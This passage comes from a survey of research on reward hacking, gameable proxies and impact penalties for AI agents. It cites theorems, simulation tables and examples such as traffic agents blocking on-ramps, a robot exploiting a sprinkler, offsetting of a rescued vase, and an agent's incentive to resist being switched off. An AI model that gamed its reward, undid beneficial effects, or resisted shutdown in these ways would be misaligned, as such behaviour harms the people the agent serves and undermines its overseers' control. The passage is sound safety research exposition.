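Skalse writes in his summary that the result for finite sets is "unlikely to be very helpful in practice", because the safe proxy may be only a tiny modification of the true reward. The first row of the table is more encouraging, since the designers can get the kitchen badly wrong and still have a safe proxy, but they would already need to know the true reward fairly well to be sure of that. Infinite sets of policies that contain no open set fall between these cases. Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an ungameable proxy and one that doesn't, and leave the general question open.

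They also study simplifications, a special kind of ungameable proxy. A simplification may turn differences in the true reward into ties, but it keeps every existing tie and never reverses the order of two policies. Counting rooms is a simplification of [1, 1.5, 2]. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification of [1, 1, 1], even though it is ungameable on the eight policies, because the true reward values the attic and the kitchen equally and the proxy does not.

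Some reward functions can't be simplified at all. If all three rooms are equally valuable, a simplification has to keep them equal, so it can only multiply all the values by the same number. Skalse and colleagues also examined a tiny environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 strict orderings of those policies. If any three of the policies tie, the fourth must tie with them.

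### Errors in the agent's model of the world

The theorem about finite sets needed a small correction because, as Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, it fails when there are only two policies. A proxy can rank two policies in the right order, rank them in the wrong order, or make them tie. The first proxy is the same as the true ranking, the second is unsafe, and the third is constant and therefore uninformative.

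The same problem arises whenever the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. For example, suppose the robot can only choose to clean the attic with probability 0, 0.5 or 1. Under any reward function, the expected reward then rises with the probability of cleaning, falls with it or stays the same. The corrected theorem therefore requires that the visit counts not all lie on one line. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the omission of this condition a minor oversight, and most realistic sets of policies meet it easily.

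Many agents plan with a world model, which predicts what each action will lead to. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mainly study errors in these models. They call a world model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. This matches the definition of a gameable proxy, except that the fault is in the model rather than the reward function.

The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because return is not linear in the model's probabilities. A wrong prediction about the first step changes where the agent expects to be at every later step, so errors compound. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compare slopes instead. At any policy, the return under the model and the return in reality each have a direction of steepest increase. If those directions differ, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they agree throughout an open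 set, the two returns must rank all policies identically. This last step works because return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and a relationship between two such functions that holds in one small region holds everywhere.

The argument works for any two ways of evaluating policies, whether they differ in the reward function or in the world model, so it includes the theorem of Skalse and colleagues as a special case. It also shows that, on any set of policies that contains an open set, a world model is exploitable unless it ranks the policies exactly as reality does or gives them all the same value. So even if designers had exactly the right reward function, an agent with a slightly wrong world model could still prefer a worse policy.

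An agent can exploit a faulty model even when it has only finitely many policies to choose from. Suppose one action keeps it in a rewarding state and another risks sending it permanently to a worthless one. If its model swaps the effects of these actions, the agent will choose the risky one. A bad reward function could also mislead an agent with two options, but the corrected theorem for reward functions guarantees that some imperfect proxy is safe. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the same conditions give no such guarantee for world models.

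Their counterexample has two states, each with one action that earns a reward, and three policies. One policy always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one does so in only one of the states. Every world model ranks these three policies correctly, however wrong its predictions are. The guarantee fails because there is no model to exploit, so the counterexample is less worrying than it may sound. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave open which conditions would guarantee a safe imperfect model on a finite set.

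They also prove a more practical result, which ignores small reversals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the outcome of any action. The effective horizon h = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. Their proof shows that no two policies can come out in opposite orders by more than

h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

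under both the model and reality. If δ is 0.01 and h is 10, the limit is about 0.83, out of a maximum return of 10. If h is 100, it is about 50 out of 100. A model that is nearly right about each step can therefore still be badly wrong about long plans. This is the worst case, and most cases are probably milder. In one of their examples with a horizon of 10, the formula allowed a reversal of 8.79 but the largest one they found was 0.66.

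### How much one reversed pair matters

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues is correct, but a proxy can fail their definition without being dangerous, because even a tiny reversal counts. When the true reward is [1, 1, 1], the proxy [1, 1, 0.999] is gameable, although no switch that raises the proxy can lower the true reward by as much as 0.001. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is also gameable, and a switch that raises it can lower the true reward by almost a whole room. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these two proxies, so estimating the loss requires other kinds of model.

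Training may also never find the reversed pair. Skalse and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to wash dishes. A policy that solved climate change instead would score badly on the proxy and extremely well on the true reward, so switching from it to washing dishes would count as gaming the proxy. But no agent is going to solve climate change while it learns to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues worry more about simple policies that score low on the proxy and high on the true reward. An agent might learn one early in training, which would lead its designers to trust the proxy, and the true reward would then fall as training continued.

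For reasons like these, *Correlated Proxies* calls the strict definition "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict", and suggest that later work could count only reversals above a certain size, or weight each one by the chance that training would encounter it. They also cite experiments by Pan and others, who built faulty proxies by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. Almost any faulty proxy fails the strict test, so failing it is little help in predicting which ones will lead to reward hacking.

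The theorem is a bigger problem for designers who want to give an AI a narrow task and leave everything else out of its reward function. Such a reward function is a proxy for everything they care about, and it almost never ranks all policies as they would. Skalse and colleagues conclude that reward functions must either include broad human values or risk being gamed. Since including those values may be intractable, they suggest limiting which policies the agent can use, limiting how hard it optimises, or using methods that don't maximise a reward, such as imitating people.

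The theorem also applies to an impact penalty that depends only on the current state and action, because task reward minus λ times impact is then just another reward function. It is gameable unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. This is only a weak objection to impact penalties, because their purpose is to keep losses small, and the theorem doesn't measure losses.

Skalse and colleagues also recommend using reward functions learned from human feedback as aids to training rather than as targets to optimise without limit. Developers would train a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then check the policy itself before deploying it. Skalse and colleagues argue that learned rewards are almost certainly gameable and "so cannot be safely optimized". That goes further than their proof, and they write elsewhere in the paper that a gameable proxy is far from certain to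 be gamed.

The advice still seems sensible, because people can then judge what the agent does without trusting the reward function. But if developers keep training until a policy passes the check, they may end up with one that only looks good, like Armstrong's marketing worlds.

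## Models of how much an imperfect goal costs

Estimating how much a gameable proxy costs takes a model of what the agent can do and what people lose when it does it.

### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of features that people value. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one means less of another. Each feature also has a minimum value. The proxy counts only some of the features.

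They prove that if an agent raises the proxy until it settles at its maximum, every omitted feature ends at its minimum. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so it couldn't have been at its maximum.

Neth gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. The best possible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true utility of 6.64. Suppose that the proxy counts only happiness and the world starts with both features at 3. The agent might take this route:

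| Stage | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Trading beauty for happiness | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Still trading | 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The agent does some good at first because it has resources to spare. After that, it gives up more and more beauty for each unit of happiness it gains. By the third row, it gives up four times as much beauty for a small gain in happiness.

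The decline stops only because beauty has a minimum value. If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would end with a true utility of about −5.7, and if it could fall to −100, about −95.7. Meanwhile, happiness would rise only from 4.25 to 4.32.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that losses can grow without limit in this way under a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of true utility, however low, the states that resources allow and that reach this level would form a closed and bounded set if features had no floors. A big enough change in any direction would then either exceed the resources or push true utility below that level. When the condition holds, optimizing any proxy that omits a feature will eventually push true utility down to any given level or below, provided the floor of an omitted feature is low enough. Diminishing returns tend to make the condition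 hold.

They also apply the model to a recommender system with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. Whichever two features the proxy includes, true utility eventually falls below its starting point.

The same model gives some support to impact penalties. If the agent must keep every omitted feature at its starting value, a gain on a suitable proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In the example above, the agent would stop at the second row, only 0.06 short of the best possible result. But it would need to protect features nobody had told it about, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

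They also consider designers who keep updating the proxy. If the agent could raise the proxy in any way, it might sacrifice a huge amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain, so switching it off immediately would give the best guaranteed result. If the agent instead keeps the omitted features unchanged, the designers can repeatedly choose a proxy made up of the features where extra resources do the most and the least good, and the world approaches its best state. Neth points out that this requires the designers to measure every feature, in which case they would hardly need a proxy.

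### When the loss is real

Neth argues that Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it can hold even when the actual floors aren't low enough to cause harm. For example, if happiness and beauty both start at 2 instead of 3, Compactness still holds, but maximising happiness raises true utility from 4 to 4.25.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. Neth maps x + y into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how it ranks states. The agent still ends up in the same bad state, but Compactness now fails because every feasible state has a utility above 0 and the set of feasible states is unbounded. Whether a proxy is harmful shouldn't depend on whether utility can fall without limit.

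Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that every best possible state has some omitted feature above its floor, so maximising the proxy can't lead to a best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than when they started. The world that starts with both features at 3 meets this condition, but the one that starts at 2 doesn't.

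These conditions seem better because they concern the world as it is. But the conclusions follow almost immediately from the result about floors, so the difficult part is deciding whether the conditions hold. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Actual Balance holds there if no number of papers could make up for all of them being insignificant, which is plausible. The box-fetching robot seems to meet only Minimal Balance, because delivering the box but breaking the vase is not the best outcome, though it is still better than no delivery.

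Neth also distinguishes two ways to measure the loss. In the example that starts at 3, maximising the proxy leaves true utility about 2.4 below the best possible state and 1.75 below doing nothing. It would therefore be worth giving up to 2.4 units of utility to find and maximise the true utility function instead. All these results concern where optimisation ends, and they don't show how soon the losses begin.

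A proxy that omits nothing can also lead to a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that is correct everywhere except at an intermediate goal, where it gives a twentieth of the final goal's reward. Suppose the final goal gives 100 points but the agent can reach it only about once in 100 steps. Pursuing it earns about 1 point per step, while waiting at the intermediate goal earns 5, so the agent waits there forever. The size of the error in the reward therefore doesn't reliably predict the size of the loss, which also depends on how much time the agent spends where the error is.

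### Staying close to a reference policy

The definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* compares a proxy's best policy with a reference policy. It requires a positive correlation, r, between the proxy and the true reward only across the situations and actions that the reference policy visits, so the proxy can be wildly wrong elsewhere.

In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars try to keep traffic moving. The true reward rises as total commuting time falls, and the proxy is average speed. Both rise together when cars drive as people normally do. But an agent trained on the proxy parks its cars across the on-ramps, so highway traffic speeds up while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

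Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much a new policy improves on the reference policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of the rewards that the reference policy collects. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the two policies differ in how often they visit each pair of situation and action. It equals the new policy's share of visits to a pair divided by the reference policy's share, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

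Suppose one kind of situation takes up 10% of the reference policy's time and 20% of the new policy's, and all other situations keep the same proportions relative to each other. Then χ² is 0.11. If r is 0.8, the true reward is certain to improve once the proxy gain exceeds 0.2 standard deviations. If that situation took up 1% of the reference policy's time, χ² would be 3.65 and the proxy gain would have to exceed 1.15 standard deviations. If the reference policy never visited it, the formula would give no guarantee.

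The remedy is to maximise the part of the formula in square brackets, which rewards proxy gains and penalises unfamiliar behaviour. Copying the reference policy exactly scores 0, so the best policy under this objective scores at least 0 and can't do worse than the reference policy, though it may not do any better.

Developers already use a similar penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on a reward learned from people's preferences. That penalty usually uses KL divergence to compare the actions the trained policy and a reference policy choose in each situation. Small differences in action can add up. In a simulation of a diabetes patient, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Comparing how often each policy visits each state detects this, because the patient spends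 time in states that the reference policy rarely reaches.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in five settings. In the tomato setting, a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with KL penalty on actions | Proxy with χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
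|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The proxy alone did worse than the reference policy every time, and the penalty on visits reversed this every time. In traffic and insulin it recovered more than four-fifths of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward, but in the pandemic setting it recovered only about a tenth. (For a chatbot that gives one answer, comparing actions and comparing visits come to the same thing, so that row compares only the two formulas.)

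These results are encouraging, but each column uses the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which designers who need a proxy don't know.

### Training for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is r, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They work out that the gain in this worst case is

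r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²).

This is never lower than the earlier limit, because it is the actual worst case. But both formulas are positive exactly when the proxy gain is greater than √((1 − r²) × χ²). Worst-case training may therefore find a better policy, but it can't guarantee an improvement where the earlier formula doesn't.

Liu and colleagues trained agents in the same five settings, with five runs each. Their policies had better worst-case results than those trained with the earlier method, and their true rewards were competitive. The worst-case improvement is partly expected, since the new method optimises the worst case directly. A broader test used 1,000 sampled reward functions at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic settings. The new policies had higher average rewards and less variation across a wide range of levels.

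They also found that the earlier method's policies sometimes visited situations that the reference policy never visits, where neither guarantee applies. The network that estimates the difference in visits hadn't trained for long enough, and training it longer greatly reduced the problem.

Both methods need a value for r, which nobody can measure without the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. A second version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It lost some of its advantage when the test included features that it hadn't seen in training, so omitted features are a problem for this method too.

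### When to stop optimising

Neth suggests another remedy, which is to stop as soon as true utility starts to fall. This works best if true utility can't recover later.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies imperfect rewards in best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimisation of the proxy. The paper proves that as n grows, the average true reward has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

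The theorem as stated covers any true reward that is bounded and never negative, which is too broad. It holds for best-of-n when the true reward changes direction at most once as answers move up the proxy's ranking. Only the first of these two invented reward models meets that condition. In model A, an answer's true reward equals its proxy rank, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% of answers are worth 0. In model B, answers are worth 1 if they rank in the bottom half or between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and 0 otherwise.

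| Number of answers, n | Average true reward, A | Average true reward, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

Stopping at the first decline works for A, but for B it would mean never going beyond a single answer and missing the peak near n = 25. B is artificial, but a real reward model may well have several separate flaws.

Finding the turning point also requires true scores for a sample of answers, perhaps from a better reward model that needs more compute. Khalaf and colleagues tested this with 60,000 answers to one prompt and a proxy that was wrong only on the top 5% of answers. They tuned a version of best-of-n that sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer. From about n = 50 onwards, this version got about 10% more true reward than always picking the top-scoring answer.

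### Repairing the proxy

Designers can also correct the proxy as its faults appear. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that first trains an agent on the proxy. People compare the agent's runs with those of a reference policy, and a neural network learns a correction to the proxy from these comparisons. The method favours corrections that lower the reward for behaviour the proxy overrated. The agent then trains on the corrected proxy, and the process repeats.

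The main guarantee is that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy. Roughly, if people had preferred the reference policy's runs, the correction would have made the agent change its policy again. The proof assumes that people compare every pair of runs without error and that the corrected proxy fits all their answers. It also assumes that they judge each run by how far its choices fell short of the best possible ones, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

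The experiments used the same settings as before, except for the language model, and each was run three times. A program, rather than people, gave noisy answers based on the true reward, so the proof's conditions didn't hold exactly. The repaired proxies still produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four settings. After two rounds of corrections, the method beat every rival in three settings and tied with one rival in traffic.

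It also performed as well as or better than the other methods when the reference policy was random, although a guarantee of doing no worse than a random policy means very little. In the insulin setting, training for longer on the repaired proxy eventually made the results worse. The repair had fixed the faults the agent had found so far, but others remained.

### Telling a worse result from a disaster

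All these guarantees compare an agent with a reference policy. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that a single point of comparison isn't enough to tell a slightly worse result from a far worse one. An agent that falls short of a very good reference policy may do no harm.

They use two points instead. The baseline value is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is what they can expect from a course of events unrelated to their preferences. Formally, it comes from the probability distribution with the shortest computer program. In the video game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, such a program might fill the world with random blocks or with nothing but air, and either would wipe out everything people had built.

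Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

In one of Marklund and colleagues' examples, a small grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 7 has destroyed about a tenth of the value people had, and one that achieves 3.9 has destroyed half. A malicious agent could push the value below 0, but they are concerned with agents that cause destruction while pursuing some other goal.

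The scale is useful because it distinguishes a broken vase from a ruined city. But it measures average performance, so it gives a low score to a small chance of total ruin. An agent that leaves things as they are 99% of the time and destroys everything 1% of the time counts as catastrophic only to degree 0.01. The orthogonal value is also hard to calculate outside simple examples.

### What the loose standard can guarantee

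None of these results guarantees that a fixed proxy will be ungameable, even in the loose sense, if designers simply write it down and have an agent maximise it. They guarantee at most that the agent will do no worse than a reference policy, and only after designers add a penalty or repair the proxy. The penalty guarantee requires that designers know how well the proxy correlates with the true reward, and that the agent does nothing the reference policy never does. The repair guarantee requires that people's comparisons are reliable.

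This guarantee is useful for driving or giving insulin, where people already do the job reasonably well and can supply the reference policy. It is much less useful for a task that nobody can do yet, because the only safe reference policy might be to do nothing, and an agent that has to stay close to doing nothing can't accomplish much.

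## Penalties on changes to the world

An impact penalty applies to the results of an agent's behaviour rather than the behaviour itself, because an agent can do a lot and still leave the world much as it would have been anyway. A robot that fetches a box takes many steps that an idle robot wouldn't, yet the room may look almost the same afterwards. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, designers have to separately choose a baseline and a way to measure how far the world deviates from it. A poor choice of either can give the agent a reason to do harm.

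### The world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein take as their baseline a world in which the attempt to switch the AI on failed. The switch depends on a signal that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Since both outcomes are possible, the AI can compare its forecast of the future if the signal arrived (X) with its forecast if the signal was blocked (¬X). They would also keep the AI in a sealed box, so that people's reactions to its existence don't count as impact.

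Everything the AI does physically changes the whole future to some degree. Suppose it makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter picks Alice over Bob partly because breakfast was apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins as a result. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to call this high impact, because any number of small events could have swung such a close vote. They therefore look for differences the AI could predict.

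One of their measures describes the world with millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to measure these facts, because the AI only estimates how it would affect them. If V is one complete set of values, the penalty could be

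R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|.

This formula can give a small R even when the AI changes a great deal, because with so many facts, each complete set of values is extremely unlikely whether the AI is on or off. Suppose a million sets are equally likely without the AI and a different million are equally likely with it. The AI has changed every possible future, but no probability has changed by more than one in a million, so R is only 0.000001. Adding up all the differences and halving the total would fix this, giving R its highest possible value of 1. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula only as an example and say that "softer" versions could also work.

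Deciding which facts to include is harder. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes an AI whose actions unbalance the Earth very slightly and so shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives a more ordinary case. An AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger mass of harmless oxygen.

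Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest taking a large set of utility functions and checking how much the expected value of each depends on whether the AI is on. The penalty is the largest of these differences. The set should include roughly everything people might care about, and they suggest an AI could help choose it.

Another of their measures uses detectability. If no evidence today can settle whether someone lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner that receives random pieces of evidence from, say, fifty years after the AI's activation. They set R to the share of the evidence that this reasoner needs before it favours one answer by more than ten to one. As written, this penalty is low for an AI that transforms the world, because such an AI leaves traces everywhere and the reasoner needs little evidence.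 The penalty should instead rise as that share falls.

Designers could also compare the overall shapes of the two forecasts, since a powerful AI would narrow the range of likely futures to those that suit its goal. This method requires fewer choices about what to measure, but it gives designers little idea of what they are comparing. An AI might also find a future that has the right shape but still serves only its own goal.

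### Letting one wanted effect through

An AI with no impact would be useless. Designers could start with the penalty weight λ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something helpful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that designers might lower λ a million times without the AI doing anything, then skip the safe range on the next step. Lindner and colleagues add that this can happen with any fixed step size.

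There may not even be a safe range of λ. Suppose a modest plan is worth 0.5 and has an impact of 10, while a drastic plan is worth 1 and has an impact of 15. As λ falls, the drastic plan becomes better than doing nothing at about 0.067. The modest plan becomes better than doing nothing only at 0.05, where the drastic plan already scores 0.25, so no value of λ makes the AI choose the modest plan.

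Overman and Bayati replace the fixed weight with one that adjusts as the agent works, and prove guarantees about how often violations occur. This helps most where people can tolerate a few violations.

Designers can also exempt one effect from the penalty. In the simplest version, the AI sends a message whose content doesn't count as impact, while everything else it does counts. This stops the AI from influencing the world by other routes, but the message could still be very dangerous.

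A safer version exempts only a result that could have happened without the AI. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random selector chooses instead if the AI is off. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, the AI's owners announce that the advice was good. Without the AI, this would happen one time in a thousand. The AI is allowed to make it far more likely, but the world in which it succeeds has to resemble the world in which a random choice happened to succeed. If the AI took over the stock exchange to make its choice win, the two worlds would look very different.

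Their most unusual proposal uses two AIs to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Alice supplies one coordinate and Bob the other. Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob is off, where the laser will miss whatever she does, so giving the right coordinate has little impact by her measure. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. In fact both are on, so the laser hits. The scheme fails if either AI can see that the other is active, because it then has to act on an assumption that contradicts what it observes.

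These methods work only for effects that designers can name in advance. Armstrong and Levinstein also acknowledge that several low-impact AIs could together have a large impact that none would have alone, as the laser example illustrates. They suggest making the AIs indifferent to one another, but they call this a patch and don't claim it proves that no other problems remain.

### Three baselines

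Krakovna and colleagues made the idea concrete enough to test in small simulated worlds. The simplest baseline they consider is the state of the world when the agent starts work. This works if only the agent can change the world, but it causes problems if people are around too.

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while a robot crosses the room. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the robot can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt first. They call this interference. A more capable agent with the starting state as its baseline might resist any lasting change, including changes people make on purpose.

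The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot leaves the dish alone. But this baseline can give an agent a reason to undo its own good work, a behavior Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

Suppose a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end, and a robot earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and costs the robot 1 point per step. If the robot leaves the vase off the belt for the remaining 18 steps, it ends with 32 points. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks after 5 steps, it ends with 45. Turner gives another example, in which an AI cures cancer and then, to keep its overall impact low, kills as many people as it saved.

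The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, removes this incentive. It compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The robot is penalized once, when it takes the vase off the belt. After that, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so breaking it would count as a new effect.

On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects. When a robot puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and from then on the vase would break even if the robot did nothing more. The agent therefore has to simulate the future at each step, comparing what happens if it takes an action and then stops with what happens if it skips the action and stops. The vase breaks only if the robot puts it on the belt, so the robot is penalized at that moment. Lindner and colleagues object that this can make harmless plans look dangerous, because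 the simulation of a jump assumes the robot stops acting afterward and so leaves out its planned landing.

The method can also make the agent careless. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), Krakovna, posting as Vika, describes a robot that opens the front door to go to the shops. When it opens the door, it receives a penalty for anything the open door may lead to, such as strangers coming in. The method then treats the open door as the default, so the robot has no reason to close it.

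In her more serious example, a car approaches a red light while a pedestrian crosses the road. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. Once the car is at the light, doing nothing means hitting the pedestrian, so the collision adds no further penalty, while braking probably would.

Each baseline fails in one of the cases described so far:

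| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | No |

Closing the door is also a kind of offsetting, so designers want an agent to undo some of its effects but not others. Krakovna suggests returning to the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. If the robot earned 5 points for every step on which the vase was safe, instead of 50 points once, it would gain 4 points per step by leaving the vase alone and would have no reason to put it back.

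Lindner and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. Many tasks have no clear end. An agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing its task also has a reason to resist being switched off. They would prefer a baseline that lets the agent undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal, but this would require a causal map of the environment. They consider offsetting unsolved.

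Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. Following the road would be a better default, but defaults like this are hard to define without writing a new one for every task.

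Chance events further complicate the choice of baseline. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and others consider a room that a person has a 10% chance of entering. If the baseline averages over both possibilities, the person's arrival looks like a deviation, and the agent may gain by keeping people out. They therefore compare each outcome with what would have happened under the same chance events, so if the person was going to walk in, they also walk in under the baseline.

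Lindner and colleagues worry more about chaotic environments, in which a robot can change the weather just by moving around. Almost everything the robot does has a large impact compared with any single alternative history, so it does nothing unless λ is very small. They recommend comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein do. This needn't bring interference back, provided the agent compares two forecasts before it acts, because the person has a 10% chance of entering in both and only locking the door would change that. However, an agent that could predict how each of its movements would affect the weather would face the problem again.

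### Counting the situations that remain reachable

Once designers have a baseline, they need a way to measure deviation from it. One option, called unreachability, is to penalise the agent when it can no longer reach the baseline state. Any irreversible change receives the maximum penalty, so breaking one vase is penalised as heavily as breaking a hundred.

Krakovna and colleagues show why this matters with a robot that has to push a box out of its way. It can push the box into a corner, where it will stay for good, or push it sideways and still be able to move it back. But moving the box back leaves the robot on the other side of it, so the robot can never restore the exact starting state. Both moves therefore get the maximum penalty, and the robot takes the shorter path, which leaves the box in the corner.

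Relative reachability takes account of every situation, not only the baseline state:

penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

Here N is the number of possible states, b is the baseline state, c is the current state, and the sum runs over every state s. In the simplest version, R(x; s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s, and 0 if it can't. The penalty is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now.

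Suppose a robot moves freely between four rooms and there are two vases, each either intact or broken. The vases can be in four possible conditions, so with four rooms there are 16 situations. From the baseline, with both vases intact, the robot can reach all 16. If it breaks one vase, it loses the 8 situations in which that vase is intact. If it breaks both, it can reach only 4.

| Vases broken | Situations still reachable | Unreachability penalty | Relative reachability penalty |
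|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |

Relative reachability also doesn't let gains cancel losses. Suppose the first vase would have broken without the robot, but the robot saves it and breaks the second. The robot can reach 8 situations whether or not it does this, but by doing it, it loses the 4 in which the first vase is broken and the second is intact. The penalty is therefore 0.25.

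This is an improvement over unreachability, but it is less sensitive to the amount of damage than the table may suggest. The penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − (1/2)ᵏ however many vases there are, so each broken vase adds half as much as the one before. The first adds 0.5 and the tenth about 0.001. If λ is 1 and smashing a vase saves the robot 0.04 points, a robot that has already broken four vases will break a fifth, because that adds only about 0.03 to the penalty.

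The formula can also account for time. If R falls by 1% for each step needed to reach a situation, the penalty applies to making situations slower to reach as well as to making them impossible to reach. Without this discount, the penalty applies only to irreversible changes. Taking the vase off the conveyor belt then carries no penalty, because the robot could always put it back, so there is nothing to offset, even with the plain inaction baseline. But the robot could also rearrange all the furniture in a building without any penalty.

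The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical because it compares every pair of situations. The example has 256 pairs, but with twenty vases instead of two there would be about 17.6 trillion. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a limited set of representative situations and giving some situations more weight, perhaps based on human feedback, since people care much more about some possibilities than others. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) notes that existing impact measures also require observing the state of the environment, but an advanced agent may work in places that nobody can observe fully.

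### Permitted changes and other people's choices

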